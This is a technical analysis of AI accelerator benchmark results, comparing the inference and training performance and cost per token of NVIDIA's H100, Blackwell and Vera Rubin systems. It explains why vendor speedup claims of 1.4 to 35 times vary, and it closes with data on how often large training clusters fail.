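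The makers' help could still favour newer products. Patel and colleagues found that the older H200's results on a single server did not change over four months, and concluded that its software was already close to the chip's limit. Neglect of the old chips is therefore probably not a large problem for DeepSeek R1, but it may be for the newer Kimi K3. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, write that neither NVIDIA nor the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, had focused on optimising chips of the H100's generation for Kimi K3.

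InferenceX's standard test uses prompts made of random tokens with nothing in common. A real service often receives the same opening text many times and can reuse its earlier calculations, but the test turns this reuse off. It also leaves out breakdowns, although its curves include an estimated hardware price.

### The claim that Blackwell would be 30 times faster

In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the GB200 NVL72 would be up to 30 times as fast as the H100 at inference. Many people took this for marketing. SemiAnalysis had pointed out that the figure came from comparing a worst case for the H100, in 8-bit arithmetic, with a reasonable case for the GB200, in 4-bit.

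Patel and colleagues tested the machines in February 2026 and found even larger gains. At 75 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as much as an H100. At 116 tokens per second, the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic produced up to 98 times as much as the H100 in 8-bit. The H100s in this comparison also ran modern serving software, so the result doesn't come from an untuned baseline like those Lee and colleagues criticised.

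Some of the gain comes from the number format. Patel and colleagues report that the later GB300 NVL72 produces up to 100 times the H100's output when the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, and up to 65 times when both use 8-bit numbers. If both maximums occur at the same interactivity, the switch to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of about 1.5.

Even when both systems use 8-bit arithmetic, the GB200's advantage varies a lot. The costs below come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, which uses the 8k/1k test and hourly costs from July 2026. Multiplying the cost ratio by 1.6, the ratio of the hourly costs, gives the ratio of output per GPU.

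| Tokens per second per user | H100, cost per million tokens | GB200, cost per million tokens | Cost ratio | Output per GPU, GB200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 | 11 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 | 25 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 | about 32 |

The ratio rises mostly because the H100's cost nearly quadruples between 54 and 100 tokens per second per user, while the GB200's rises by about a third. To answer each user faster, the H100 system has to cut the number of requests it handles at once from about 95 to 16.

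DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model doesn't fit on one server, and the GPUs have to exchange results over the slower network between servers. The GPUs in a GB200 rack can use the rack's fast links instead.

As the H100 nears its maximum speed per user, its output per GPU becomes very small, so almost any new machine that can still serve large batches will look far better. Above that maximum, no ratio can be calculated. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, the H100 and GB200 curves overlap up to about 122 tokens per second per user, and the 98-fold gain was measured at 116, close to that limit. An operator that never sells answers at that speed won't get a 98-fold gain.

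Patel and colleagues found that the new system produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the old one at 40 tokens per second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. Few operators ran at the higher speed in February 2026. A typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 in 8-bit arithmetic delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user, they found, so the smaller gain is a better guide for ordinary services. A roughly tenfold fall in cost per token is still very large for one chip generation.

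NVIDIA has claimed several different gains based on this benchmark. In October 2025, it said that Blackwell was 15 times as fast as the previous generation. *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that four months later, NVIDIA used newer results to claim up to 50 times the output per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token for the GB300. These claims could all be correct, because they refer to different systems, dates and measures.

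InferenceX shows that a 30-fold gain like the one Huang claimed in 2024 is possible, and that at about 100 tokens per second per user it doesn't require 4-bit arithmetic. The test can't confirm his exact claim because it used a version of DeepSeek R1 released in May 2025. The gain also comes from the chip, the rack and the software together. Comparing the GB200 with the B200 comes much closer to isolating the rack's effect.

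### The same chip in a rack and in a server

The GB200 rack and the B200 server use the same Blackwell processor dies, but the fastest links join 72 GPUs in the rack and only eight in the server. The machines also have different CPUs and connect them to the GPUs differently, so the comparison is imperfect. But if the GB200 does much better with the same model and software, most of the difference should come from integration rather than from a faster chip.

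A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek R1 should benefit from a bigger group. Most of R1's parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. In each expert layer, a small routing calculation sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and every token also uses one shared expert. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

If an operator spreads the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 8, each GPU holds 4 experts per layer instead of 32. Each GPU then has fewer parameters to read and more memory for users' conversations. It also receives tokens for its experts from eight times as many GPUs, so it does more calculations for each parameter it reads, which raises the operations per byte in the roofline model.

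This requires a lot of communication between the GPUs. In each of about 60 layers, they send tokens to the right experts and then send the results back, which makes roughly 120 exchanges for every pass through the model. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, from May 2026, the network between B200 servers carried only 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, one eighteenth of the speed inside the rack. Fast links let the GPUs calculate while data is still arriving, but on the slower network they would have to wait.

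That test used 4-bit arithmetic, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. Both machines ran NVIDIA's serving software, used separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode, and had multi-token prediction switched on. (This is speculative decoding in which the model drafts the extra tokens itself.) The rack's advantage was small at low speeds, large in the middle and absent at the top:

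| Tokens per second per user | GB200, tokens per second per GPU | B200, tokens per second per GPU | Output ratio | Cost advantage of the GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

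The rack's cost advantage is smaller than its output advantage because each GPU costs more per hour in the rack ($2.21) than in the server ($1.95), according to SemiAnalysis. At 25 tokens per second, the rack's extra output barely covers its higher cost.

The configurations fit the explanation about communication. The B200s mostly spread the experts over eight GPUs, the largest group their fast links allow. In the two best GB200 configurations for the middle of the curve, at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user, the rack used groups of 32. At about 207 and above, it used groups of eight, like the B200s, and lost most of its advantage. At those speeds there are so few requests that many experts in a large group would be idle.

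The peak ratio of 4.39 is an estimate. SemiAnalysis lists no measured GB200 result between 91 and 164 tokens per second per user, so the value at 125 comes from the curve it drew between them. A straight line between the two points would give a ratio of about 5.0, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale about 3.4. The GB200's advantage doesn't depend on the choice of curve, because it produced 1,149 tokens per second per GPU at a measured 164 per user, about twice what the B200 produced at the easier speed of 151.

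In February, the same comparison had given almost the opposite result. Patel and colleagues found that the GB200 produced almost three times as much as the B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but at 130 it had nearly no advantage and cost more per token. The May article shows the rack's largest gain at about 130.

The February text doesn't give the number format, prompt length or multi-token prediction setting for that chart, so the cause of the change can't be determined from the text alone. The February tests also used software that was three months older and an InfiniBand network, while the May test used Ethernet. The most likely explanation is multi-token prediction. If each pass through the model yields about two tokens instead of one, every user gets answers about twice as fast from a batch of the same size, and the whole pattern would shift to about twice the speed. The results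 are consistent with this. In February the advantage was large at 60 and gone by 130, and in May it was largest at 125 and gone by 250.

Patel and colleagues found that turning on multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens on the GB300 rack from about $2.35 to $0.11, at 150 tokens per second per user. This 21-fold difference on a single machine is far larger than any difference between the GB200 and the B200. They found no significant effect on accuracy, so an operator has little reason to leave multi-token prediction off if the model supports it.

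A later SemiAnalysis page is closer to the May results than to the February ones. It shows the GB200 producing 2.4 times as much as the B200 at 76 tokens per second per user and 3.6 times as much at 120. The rack's advantage with DeepSeek R1 therefore seems real, but a claim like "the rack is three times as fast" is unclear without the speed per user and the software settings.

NVIDIA reported nearly 50% more performance per GPU for the GB200 NVL72 rack than for a B200 server on an interactive MLPerf test with Llama 3.1 405B, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. But only the rack used separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Patel and colleagues found that this technique also helps B200s in the middle of the curve, so the gain can't all be credited to the rack.

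### Other models and other software

In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that NVIDIA presented InferenceX costs with 4-bit arithmetic, short prompts and an aggressive form of multi-token prediction, all of which favoured NVIDIA. AMD says that with 8-bit arithmetic and no multi-token prediction, its MI355X is cheaper than the GB300 NVL72 at high concurrency and 60 or more tokens per second per user.

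AMD's selection is no more neutral. Patel and colleagues say that the leading laboratories combine 4-bit arithmetic with separate prefill and decode and widely spread experts, and that AMD's software handled this combination badly at the time. AMD's comparison therefore has little relevance for customers who use these methods, and more for the companies that were still selling DeepSeek R1 in 8-bit form.

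A different model can also reverse the result for the rack. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the GB200 rack with the B200 at three speeds. The rack costs less at one speed (4.3 cents per million tokens against 6.1) and more at the other two (13.6 cents against 8.3, and 19.2 against 15.8).

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX, which is closer to how programmers now use AI. It replays 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, including the growing conversations and the helpers that the agent starts. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so speed depends heavily on whether the system can find and reuse its stored calculations.

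With the model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat the corresponding racks on output per dollar, despite the racks' fast links. They attribute this to software, because the program that assigns requests to GPUs could become a bottleneck and nobody had written well-tuned code for spreading this model over many GPUs. In one GB200 configuration, the system reused only 28.8% of the stored context, although 96.0% was theoretically possible, because it sent returning sessions to GPUs that didn't hold their data.

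Racks can still serve agents well. Artificial Analysis, a separate benchmarking firm, measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports clear benefits from rack-scale systems and a large gain for Blackwell over the previous generation. Quilici and colleagues also expect the racks to improve on MiniMax M3. Their results show that installing a rack isn't enough to achieve integration, because the software has to suit each model.

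Software may limit even the highest speed in a benchmark. Until August 2026, the fastest InferenceX result for the model GLM-5 in the 8k/1k test was 181 tokens per second per user, on a GB300 rack. Then a program called TileRT reached 340 on a single eight-GPU B200 server, according to SemiAnalysis. Most serving software launches thousands of small programs on the GPU one after another, and at high speeds the pauses between them take up much of the time. TileRT combines them into one program that keeps running, and it needed neither a rack nor a new chip to reach this speed. However, it could serve only one request at a time, so its output per GPU was low.

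When InferenceX has no result for a chip at 200 tokens per second per user, nobody has yet submitted a configuration that reaches that speed. Better software might reach it on the same hardware, which weakens one argument that new designs make new services possible. A physical limit would be stronger evidence that a chip can't reach a given speed, but that limit may be far above 200. By SemiAnalysis's calculation, the B200 server's memory bandwidth would allow about 3,000 tokens per second per user for GLM-5 in 4-bit arithmetic.

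Benchmarks like these measure how fast a working machine does a specific task with specific software. They are much better evidence than a peak specification, and with good hourly prices they can be used to calculate the cost per token while the machine is running. They don't measure how many of the hours an operator pays for the machine will actually run, which mattered a great deal for the first GB200 racks because they often broke down.

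## Why one system has been called 1.4, 10 and 35 times better

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is NVIDIA's successor to the GB200 and GB300 racks. Like them, it joins 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain. In 2026, NVIDIA and its partners published gains for it ranging from 1.4-fold to 35-fold. These figures are compatible because they are for different tasks and speeds and are relative to different older systems. Some are also per GPU, while others are per megawatt or per dollar.

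None of the main specifications rose by close to 10 or 35 times. According to the team behind vLLM (2026), a program for serving models, each GPU in the new system has five times the GB200's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, about 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and 1.7 times the bandwidth of its links to other GPUs. If a model runs in the same way on both machines, with the same number of users, the new one can be at most about five times as fast, or about 2.4 times if memory bandwidth sets the limit. A larger speedup requires a change in how the model runs or in the number of users.

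NVIDIA announced some of the large figures before anyone had published a measurement. In February, it projected up to 10 times the throughput per megawatt for mixture-of-experts models. In May, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Launches*, it claimed 35 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt, but that figure was for Rubin racks working with a second kind of accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX. On its product page, NVIDIA promises a tenth of the GB200's cost per token on the model Kimi-K2-Thinking and notes that the performance is "subject to change".

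Measurements began in July, when the cloud company CoreWeave tested a rack. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) presented NVIDIA's own tests. The first MLPerf results followed in September, which NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page summarizes as a gain of up to 3.7 times. In November, NVIDIA published training results (NVIDIA, 2026) and a separate post on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test with AI agents (NVIDIA, 2026).

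| Date | Who measured | Task | Baseline | Operating point (tokens per second per user) | Gain | Per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | CoreWeave | DeepSeek R1, single prompts | GB200, 2025 software | 150 | 10 | megawatt |
| July | CoreWeave, compared again by Ibarra and colleagues | The same | GB300, July 2026 software | Up to 100; about 200; 300 | 2; 4; 5.4 | megawatt |
| August | NVIDIA | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents (AgentX) | GB300 | 160 | 30 | megawatt |
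| August | NVIDIA | The same | GB300 | "Up to" | 35 | dollar |
| September | NVIDIA and partners | DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-VL (MLPerf Inference v6.1) | GB300 | From no time limit to a strict one | 1.75 to 3.7 | GPU |
| October | vLLM, with NVIDIA | Coding agents (AgentX) | GB200 | Equal for both systems | 7.8 | GPU |
| November | NVIDIA and partners | Training seven models (MLPerf Training v6.1) | GB300 | None | 1.4 to 2 | GPU |
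| November | NVIDIA | Kimi K3, agents (MLPerf Endpoints v1.0) | GB300 | At least 50, including the wait for the first token | 11 | kilowatt |

### The tenfold gain in July

CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack from Dell, with about 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens. At 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about 800,000 output tokens per second per megawatt, and the GB200 produced 80,000. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, misreported the two figures in a headline as output at "the Same 150MW", although 150 was the speed per user and the power was one megawatt.

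CoreWeave used the same techniques on both racks: 4-bit numbers, multi-token prediction, separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and experts spread over many GPUs. But the GB200 result dated from 2025, as Ibarra and colleagues pointed out a day later. They replaced it with their own results from July 2026, counting tokens and power the way CoreWeave had. In the table below, the two ranges at 150 tokens per second follow from their remark that Rubin's lead grows steadily up to about 200.

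| Tokens per second per user | Per megawatt, over the 2025 GB200 | Per megawatt, over the 2026 GB300 | Per dollar, over the 2025 GB200 | Per dollar, over the 2026 GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, up to about 100 | Under 3 at the lowest speeds | About 2 | A little over 2 at the lowest speeds | About 1.5 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 | Nearly 8 | Between 1.5 and 3 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 | About 5 | About 3 |
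| 300 | GB200 too slow | 5.4 | GB200 too slow | GB200 too slow |

The last two columns show how much of Rubin's gain comes from comparing it with a GB200 running older software. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin is nearly eight times cheaper per token than the GB200 was in 2025, but at most about three times cheaper than the GB200 in 2026. The GB200's hardware and hourly cost are the same in both columns, so new software must have cut its cost per token by a factor of at least 2.7. At this speed, the gain from software is at least about as large as the gain from Rubin itself.

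The July announcement also promised a tenth of the GB200's cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). SemiAnalysis's estimates of what the racks cost to own put the gain below tenfold, even against the 2025 baseline.

One argument for using the old results is that they compare two systems when both had new software, the GB200 in 2025 and Rubin in July 2026. Ibarra and colleagues agree that this is fair in some ways, and CoreWeave expects Rubin to improve over the following months as the GB200 did. But Rubin can run programs written for the Blackwell generation, whereas Blackwell could not run those written for its predecessor. This gave Rubin's software a head start, so comparing the two systems at the same age probably still favors Rubin.

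Other features of the test worked against Rubin. DeepSeek R1 is small by 2026 standards, and single short prompts make little use of Rubin's larger and faster memory. So the tenfold figure isn't simply too high or too low, but it is a poor guide for someone who already runs a GB200 with current software. CoreWeave writes that one such customer, a search company, expects "a similar jump" in output per GPU. Based on the July 2026 figures, that company should expect much less unless it sells answers at unusually high speeds.

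Ibarra and colleagues use the figure of 5.4 for two different comparisons. In their opening summary, it is Rubin's gain over the GB200. In their detailed comparison, it is the gain over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user, a speed the GB200 doesn't reach. They don't take this gain as a sign that Rubin is pulling further ahead, because at that speed the GB300 is at the limit of its range and can serve hardly any users.

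### Why the ratio grows near the old machine's limit

A made-up example shows how a modest improvement can produce a very large ratio. Suppose that each time an old machine writes one token for every user, it spends 5 milliseconds on work that doesn't depend on the number of users, such as reading the model's parameters, plus a little more time on each user. A new machine does both kinds of work twice as fast, so its fixed part takes 2.5 milliseconds.

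If each user is to receive 100 tokens per second, a step may take 10 milliseconds. The old machine then has 5 milliseconds left for its users, and the new one has 7.5. The new machine also needs only half as much time per user, so it can serve 2 × 7.5 ÷ 5 = 3 times as many people. The same calculation at other speeds gives:

| Tokens per second per user | Time per step | Left for users, old machine | Left for users, new machine | Output ratio |
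|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 15 ms | 17.5 ms | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 5 ms | 7.5 ms | 3 |
| 150 | 6.7 ms | 1.7 ms | 4.2 ms | 5 |
| 180 | 5.6 ms | 0.56 ms | 3.1 ms | 11 |
| 190 | 5.3 ms | 0.26 ms | 2.8 ms | 21 |
| 200 | 5 ms | 0 | 2.5 ms | No limit |

The new machine is twice as fast in every row. The advantage comes out as 3, 11 or 21 times only because of the speed the tester chose for the comparison. If the tester instead gave both machines the same number of users and compared how quickly each user got an answer, the new machine would be 2 times faster in every case.

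Ibarra and colleagues describe the same pattern in real machines, though it is less neat. At high speeds per user, Blackwell's batches shrink and its output per GPU drops quickly, while Rubin is still on a flatter part of its curve. Rubin's output also drops steeply at higher speeds, from about 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt at 150 tokens per second per user to 96,446 at 300 and 70,703 at 350. A comparison at 350 could easily show a huge gain for NVIDIA's next system over Rubin.

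The large ratios are still useful to a company that sells very fast answers, because it gets many times more of them from each new machine. In SemiAnalysis's comparison for DeepSeek R1, only Rubin has a result at 350 tokens per second per user, where it costs $4.18 per million output tokens. This partly supports the view that new designs make new services possible, though better software may yet bring the older racks to that speed. At ordinary speeds, the gain per dollar over a current GB200 was about 1.5 times.

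### The 30-fold and 35-fold gains in August

NVIDIA's August test used a more demanding baseline, the GB300, and a more current task, DeepSeek V4 Pro running on SemiAnalysis's AgentX test. NVIDIA reported in its technical post a gain of up to 30 times per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis's own AgentX data for this model contained no GB300 result at 200 tokens per second per user, so 160 was probably close to the top of the GB300's range, where ratios grow fastest.

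Koparkar wrote that the results were still awaiting SemiAnalysis's review. SemiAnalysis released AgentX 1.0 the same day, August 24, and software for the test was changing quickly. Quilici and colleagues describe a single change to SGLang, another serving program, that raised output on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141%. The change makes the system write answers for a while between reading prompts. Applying it to only one of two machines would change the ratio of their outputs by a factor of 2.4.

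The same change lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. The usual measure of interactivity misses this wait because it starts counting only when the first token arrives. According to Quilici and colleagues, most live services for agents keep the wait at 0.2 to 5 seconds for at least 90% of requests. A high speed per user would be of little use to a programmer at a screen who had to wait a minute for the first token.

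NVIDIA's 35-fold gain in cost efficiency is larger than its gain in power efficiency, which is odd for a more expensive machine. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 per hour to own, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Since the Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much as the GB300, its gain in cost efficiency over the GB300 at any one operating point can exceed its gain in power efficiency only if it draws more than 1.5 times as much power.

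In SemiAnalysis's July data, by contrast, Rubin's lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user was larger per megawatt (5.4-fold) than per dollar (about fivefold). This implies that a Rubin GPU uses about 1.4 times as much power as a GB300. If that ratio also held in August, 30-fold per megawatt would be about 28-fold per dollar. NVIDIA may have used other costs or counted power differently, or its two maximums may come from different points on the curve. Koparkar doesn't give the hourly costs behind the figure, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

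### The MLPerf Inference results in September

MLPerf runs the same models under different time limits, so its results show the effect of speed. The gains below compare throughput per GPU, calculated by dividing the throughputs listed in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* by the number of GPUs. This matters for DeepSeek R1 because, with no time limit, the GB300 entry has 2.3 times Rubin's total output but used 288 GPUs, compared with Rubin's 72.

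| Time limit | DeepSeek R1, gain per GPU over the GB300 | Qwen3-VL, gain per GPU over the GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.8 |
| Moderate (80 milliseconds per token for R1, 12 seconds per request for Qwen3-VL) | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Strict (15 milliseconds per token for R1, 1.5 seconds per request for Qwen3-VL) | 2.5 | 3.7 |

NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 3.7x" is the largest of these six gains per GPU. At SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, the six correspond to 1.2 to 2.5 times as much work per dollar. Qwen3-VL is a model that reads both images and text, and the test has it sort products from an online shop's catalogue.

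In the strict Qwen3-VL test, Rubin handled about 18.2 requests per second per GPU, compared with 4.8 for the GB300 rack, 2.5 for a 16-GPU GB200 entry and 1.6 for an eight-GPU B300 server. All three baselines are Blackwell systems, so the same Rubin result could be reported as a gain over Blackwell of 3.7, 7 or 11 times. NVIDIA's headline uses the GB300 rack, which gives the smallest gain and is also the most useful baseline for a buyer who wants to know what the newest rack adds.

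Software alone has improved the GB300's results by similar amounts. In April, NVIDIA reported that work by the cloud company Nebius had raised the rack's throughput on the DeepSeek R1 test with the moderate limit by up to 2.7 times in six months. That is more than Rubin's 2.3-fold lead over the GB300 on the same test in September. If NVIDIA had compared Rubin with the GB300's first results, the gain would have been at least six-fold.

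The Rubin entries were previews, but they are better evidence than the August figures because they went through MLPerf's review by other companies.

### The MLPerf Endpoints result in November

MLPerf Endpoints tests AI systems on recorded programming sessions and office tasks. NVIDIA reported more than 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt when running Kimi K3 with at least 50 tokens per second for each user. A footnote to NVIDIA's post gives enough detail to recalculate the gain in several units. Neither NVIDIA nor SemiAnalysis published the per-dollar figures, which are based on SemiAnalysis's hourly costs.

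| Measure | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.7 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.77 | $14.24 | 19 times cheaper |

So a single pair of runs gives a gain of 11, 19 or 28. NVIDIA used 11, which is the right figure for an operator limited by power, but one limited by budget would use 19.

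All of these ratios are so high because the GB300 system handled only one request per GPU, while Rubin handled 32 (see the row for simultaneous requests). The GB300 system, with 48 requests on 48 GPUs, was at the very end of its useful range. Hardly anyone would pay $14 per million tokens to run a service that way if a slightly lower speed cost far less.

The GB300 reaches its limit at 50 tokens per second, an easy speed in the July test, because Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek R1 and the conversations are much longer. In the longer sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Endpoints also includes the wait for the first token in its measure of speed. To deliver a 400-token answer at 50 tokens per second, a system has to finish within 8 seconds. If the first token takes 2.3 seconds, the rest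 must arrive at about 70 per second.

The two runs don't match exactly either. Rubin delivered 50.4 tokens per second per user and the GB300 delivered 56.2, so the older system ran faster than the comparison required. With a few more users, its speed per user would have fallen closer to 50 and its total output would have risen. For a system with only 48 users, adding 12 is a 25% increase. Estimating both systems' output at exactly 50 tokens per second per user would probably have given a smaller ratio.

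The footnote's power figures, by contrast, make the gain smaller than SemiAnalysis's July figures would. The footnote lists 3.15 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU and 1.25 for each GB300, a ratio of 2.5, whereas SemiAnalysis's figures implied about 1.4. With the lower ratio, the same two runs would show about a 20-fold gain per kilowatt instead of 11-fold. NVIDIA calls the power figure "provisioned power" in its text and "operating power" in the footnote. The two can differ a lot, because a data centre must reserve enough electricity for a busy machine even when the machine has little to do. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result is still provisional.

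NVIDIA also compared speeds at the same number of simultaneous requests. Across Kimi K3 and two smaller models, Rubin answered each user 3 to 5 times as fast as the GB300, while its throughput per kilowatt was 5 to 10 times as high. The speed comparison is harder to inflate because neither system has to run at the end of its range to match the other.

### Training gains and their cost

The gains are much smaller in training, where no user is waiting for an answer, so a tester can't choose a speed that the old machine barely reaches. MLPerf Training v6.1 compared Rubin with a well-tuned GB300 on seven tasks, using equal numbers of GPUs for each. The last column below is each gain divided by 1.51, the ratio of the hourly costs ($3.57 and $2.36). Neither NVIDIA nor SemiAnalysis has published these results.

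| Training task | Gain per GPU | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In the best case, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes. At the estimated costs, the Rubin run comes to about $252 and the GB300 run to $323. On two of the other tasks, by the same estimates, the Rubin rack is faster but costs more.

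These per-dollar figures are sensitive to the cost estimates. SemiAnalysis's other source for hourly costs, its benchmark site, lists the GB300 at $2.31, which would make Rubin look slightly worse. If Rubin cost 10% less than estimated, it would at least break even on all seven tasks. Rubin's training software will presumably improve too. NVIDIA says reruns with newer software have already shortened three of the tasks, though MLCommons hasn't verified those reruns. But no plausible correction would raise a gain of 1.4 or 2 to 10.

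Rubin was only 1.4 times better in reinforcement learning, even though part of that job is inference, where it had its largest gains. In this kind of training, the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A likely reason for the small gain is that nobody is waiting for these answers, so the older rack can generate them in large batches, at the speeds where Rubin's lead is smallest.

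The evidence on training so far fits the view that new hardware helps by lowering cost, though at this early stage it had lowered cost only a little. Using more of the older GPUs could also shorten training. NVIDIA's fastest DeepSeek-V3 run in this round used 10,240 GB300s rather than Rubin GPUs.

### Questions to ask of any multiple

The differences between these figures come down to four questions:

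- **Which older system, with software from when?** Replacing a 2025 baseline with a current one cut Rubin's gain per dollar from nearly 8 to 3 or less at the same speed.
- **Which task?** Training and inference gave very different results, and so did short prompts and long sessions with agents.
- **Which point on the curve?** It helps to ask how many requests the older system was handling for each GPU. If the answer is one, the ratio mostly describes the older system's limit.
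- **Per what?** The Endpoints result was 28-fold per GPU, 19-fold per dollar and 11-fold per kilowatt.

vLLM's October result puts Rubin at 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on AgentX, with both systems at the same speed per user. However, the newer GB300 had been on sale for about a year. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as much as the GB200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a test with fixed prompts. If the GB300's lead were as large on AgentX, Rubin's throughput per GPU would be 2.8 times the GB300's. A Rubin GPU also costs 1.94 times as much per hour as a GB200, so its throughput per dollar is about 4 times the GB200's, which is still a large gain for one or two generations.

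*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported on November 5 that InferenceX had since added Rubin. Later that month, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) said that Rubin leads on AgentX but gave no figures for that result.

Shan and colleagues also give a reason to compare Rubin with other companies' systems, not only NVIDIA's older ones. On AgentX with the model Qwen3.5, Google's seventh-generation TPU in 8-bit arithmetic did more work per dollar than the GB300 in 4-bit. In response, NVIDIA had engineers and AI agents work on the GB300's software at night and on weekends, but its first new entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than the TPU across most of the curve. A customer who can rent TPUs would need a comparison between them and Rubin on their own kind of work.

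## Breakdowns, repairs and software after delivery

When thousands of accelerators train a large model for weeks or months, some of them will fail. Operators' records show how often this happens, how much paid time is lost, and how much faster the same chips can become after delivery as engineers improve the software.

### How often large jobs fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

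The individual parts were fairly reliable. The 419 interruptions average one per GPU every 5.8 years. But large training jobs are usually synchronous, meaning all the GPUs work in step and exchange results after each step. If one fails, the rest have to stop. A job on twice as many GPUs should therefore fail about twice as often.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before failing, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. The paper projects 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. These numbers are rough, since the projections match the larger cluster's average of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, but at that rate a 1,024-GPU job should last about 29 hours, not 7.9. Meta's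 Llama 3 run also went longer between failures than projected for its size.

Most users of a shared cluster rarely notice hardware failures. On the larger of the two clusters, these failures affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs used 18.7% of the GPU time. A failing large job can also disrupt smaller ones. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, and because it had priority, it pushed other jobs off their machines 548 times.

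Three reports from 2026 add newer data. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200s that trained a model called Solar Open. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a model that anyone can download, on GB300 NVL72 racks. Counting every eight GPUs as one server gives these failure rates:

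| Job | GPUs | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's two research clusters, A100 | Jobs above 128 | 6.5 and 2.3 |
| Meta, Llama 3, H100 | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 |
| Solar Open, B200 | 480 | 7.1 |
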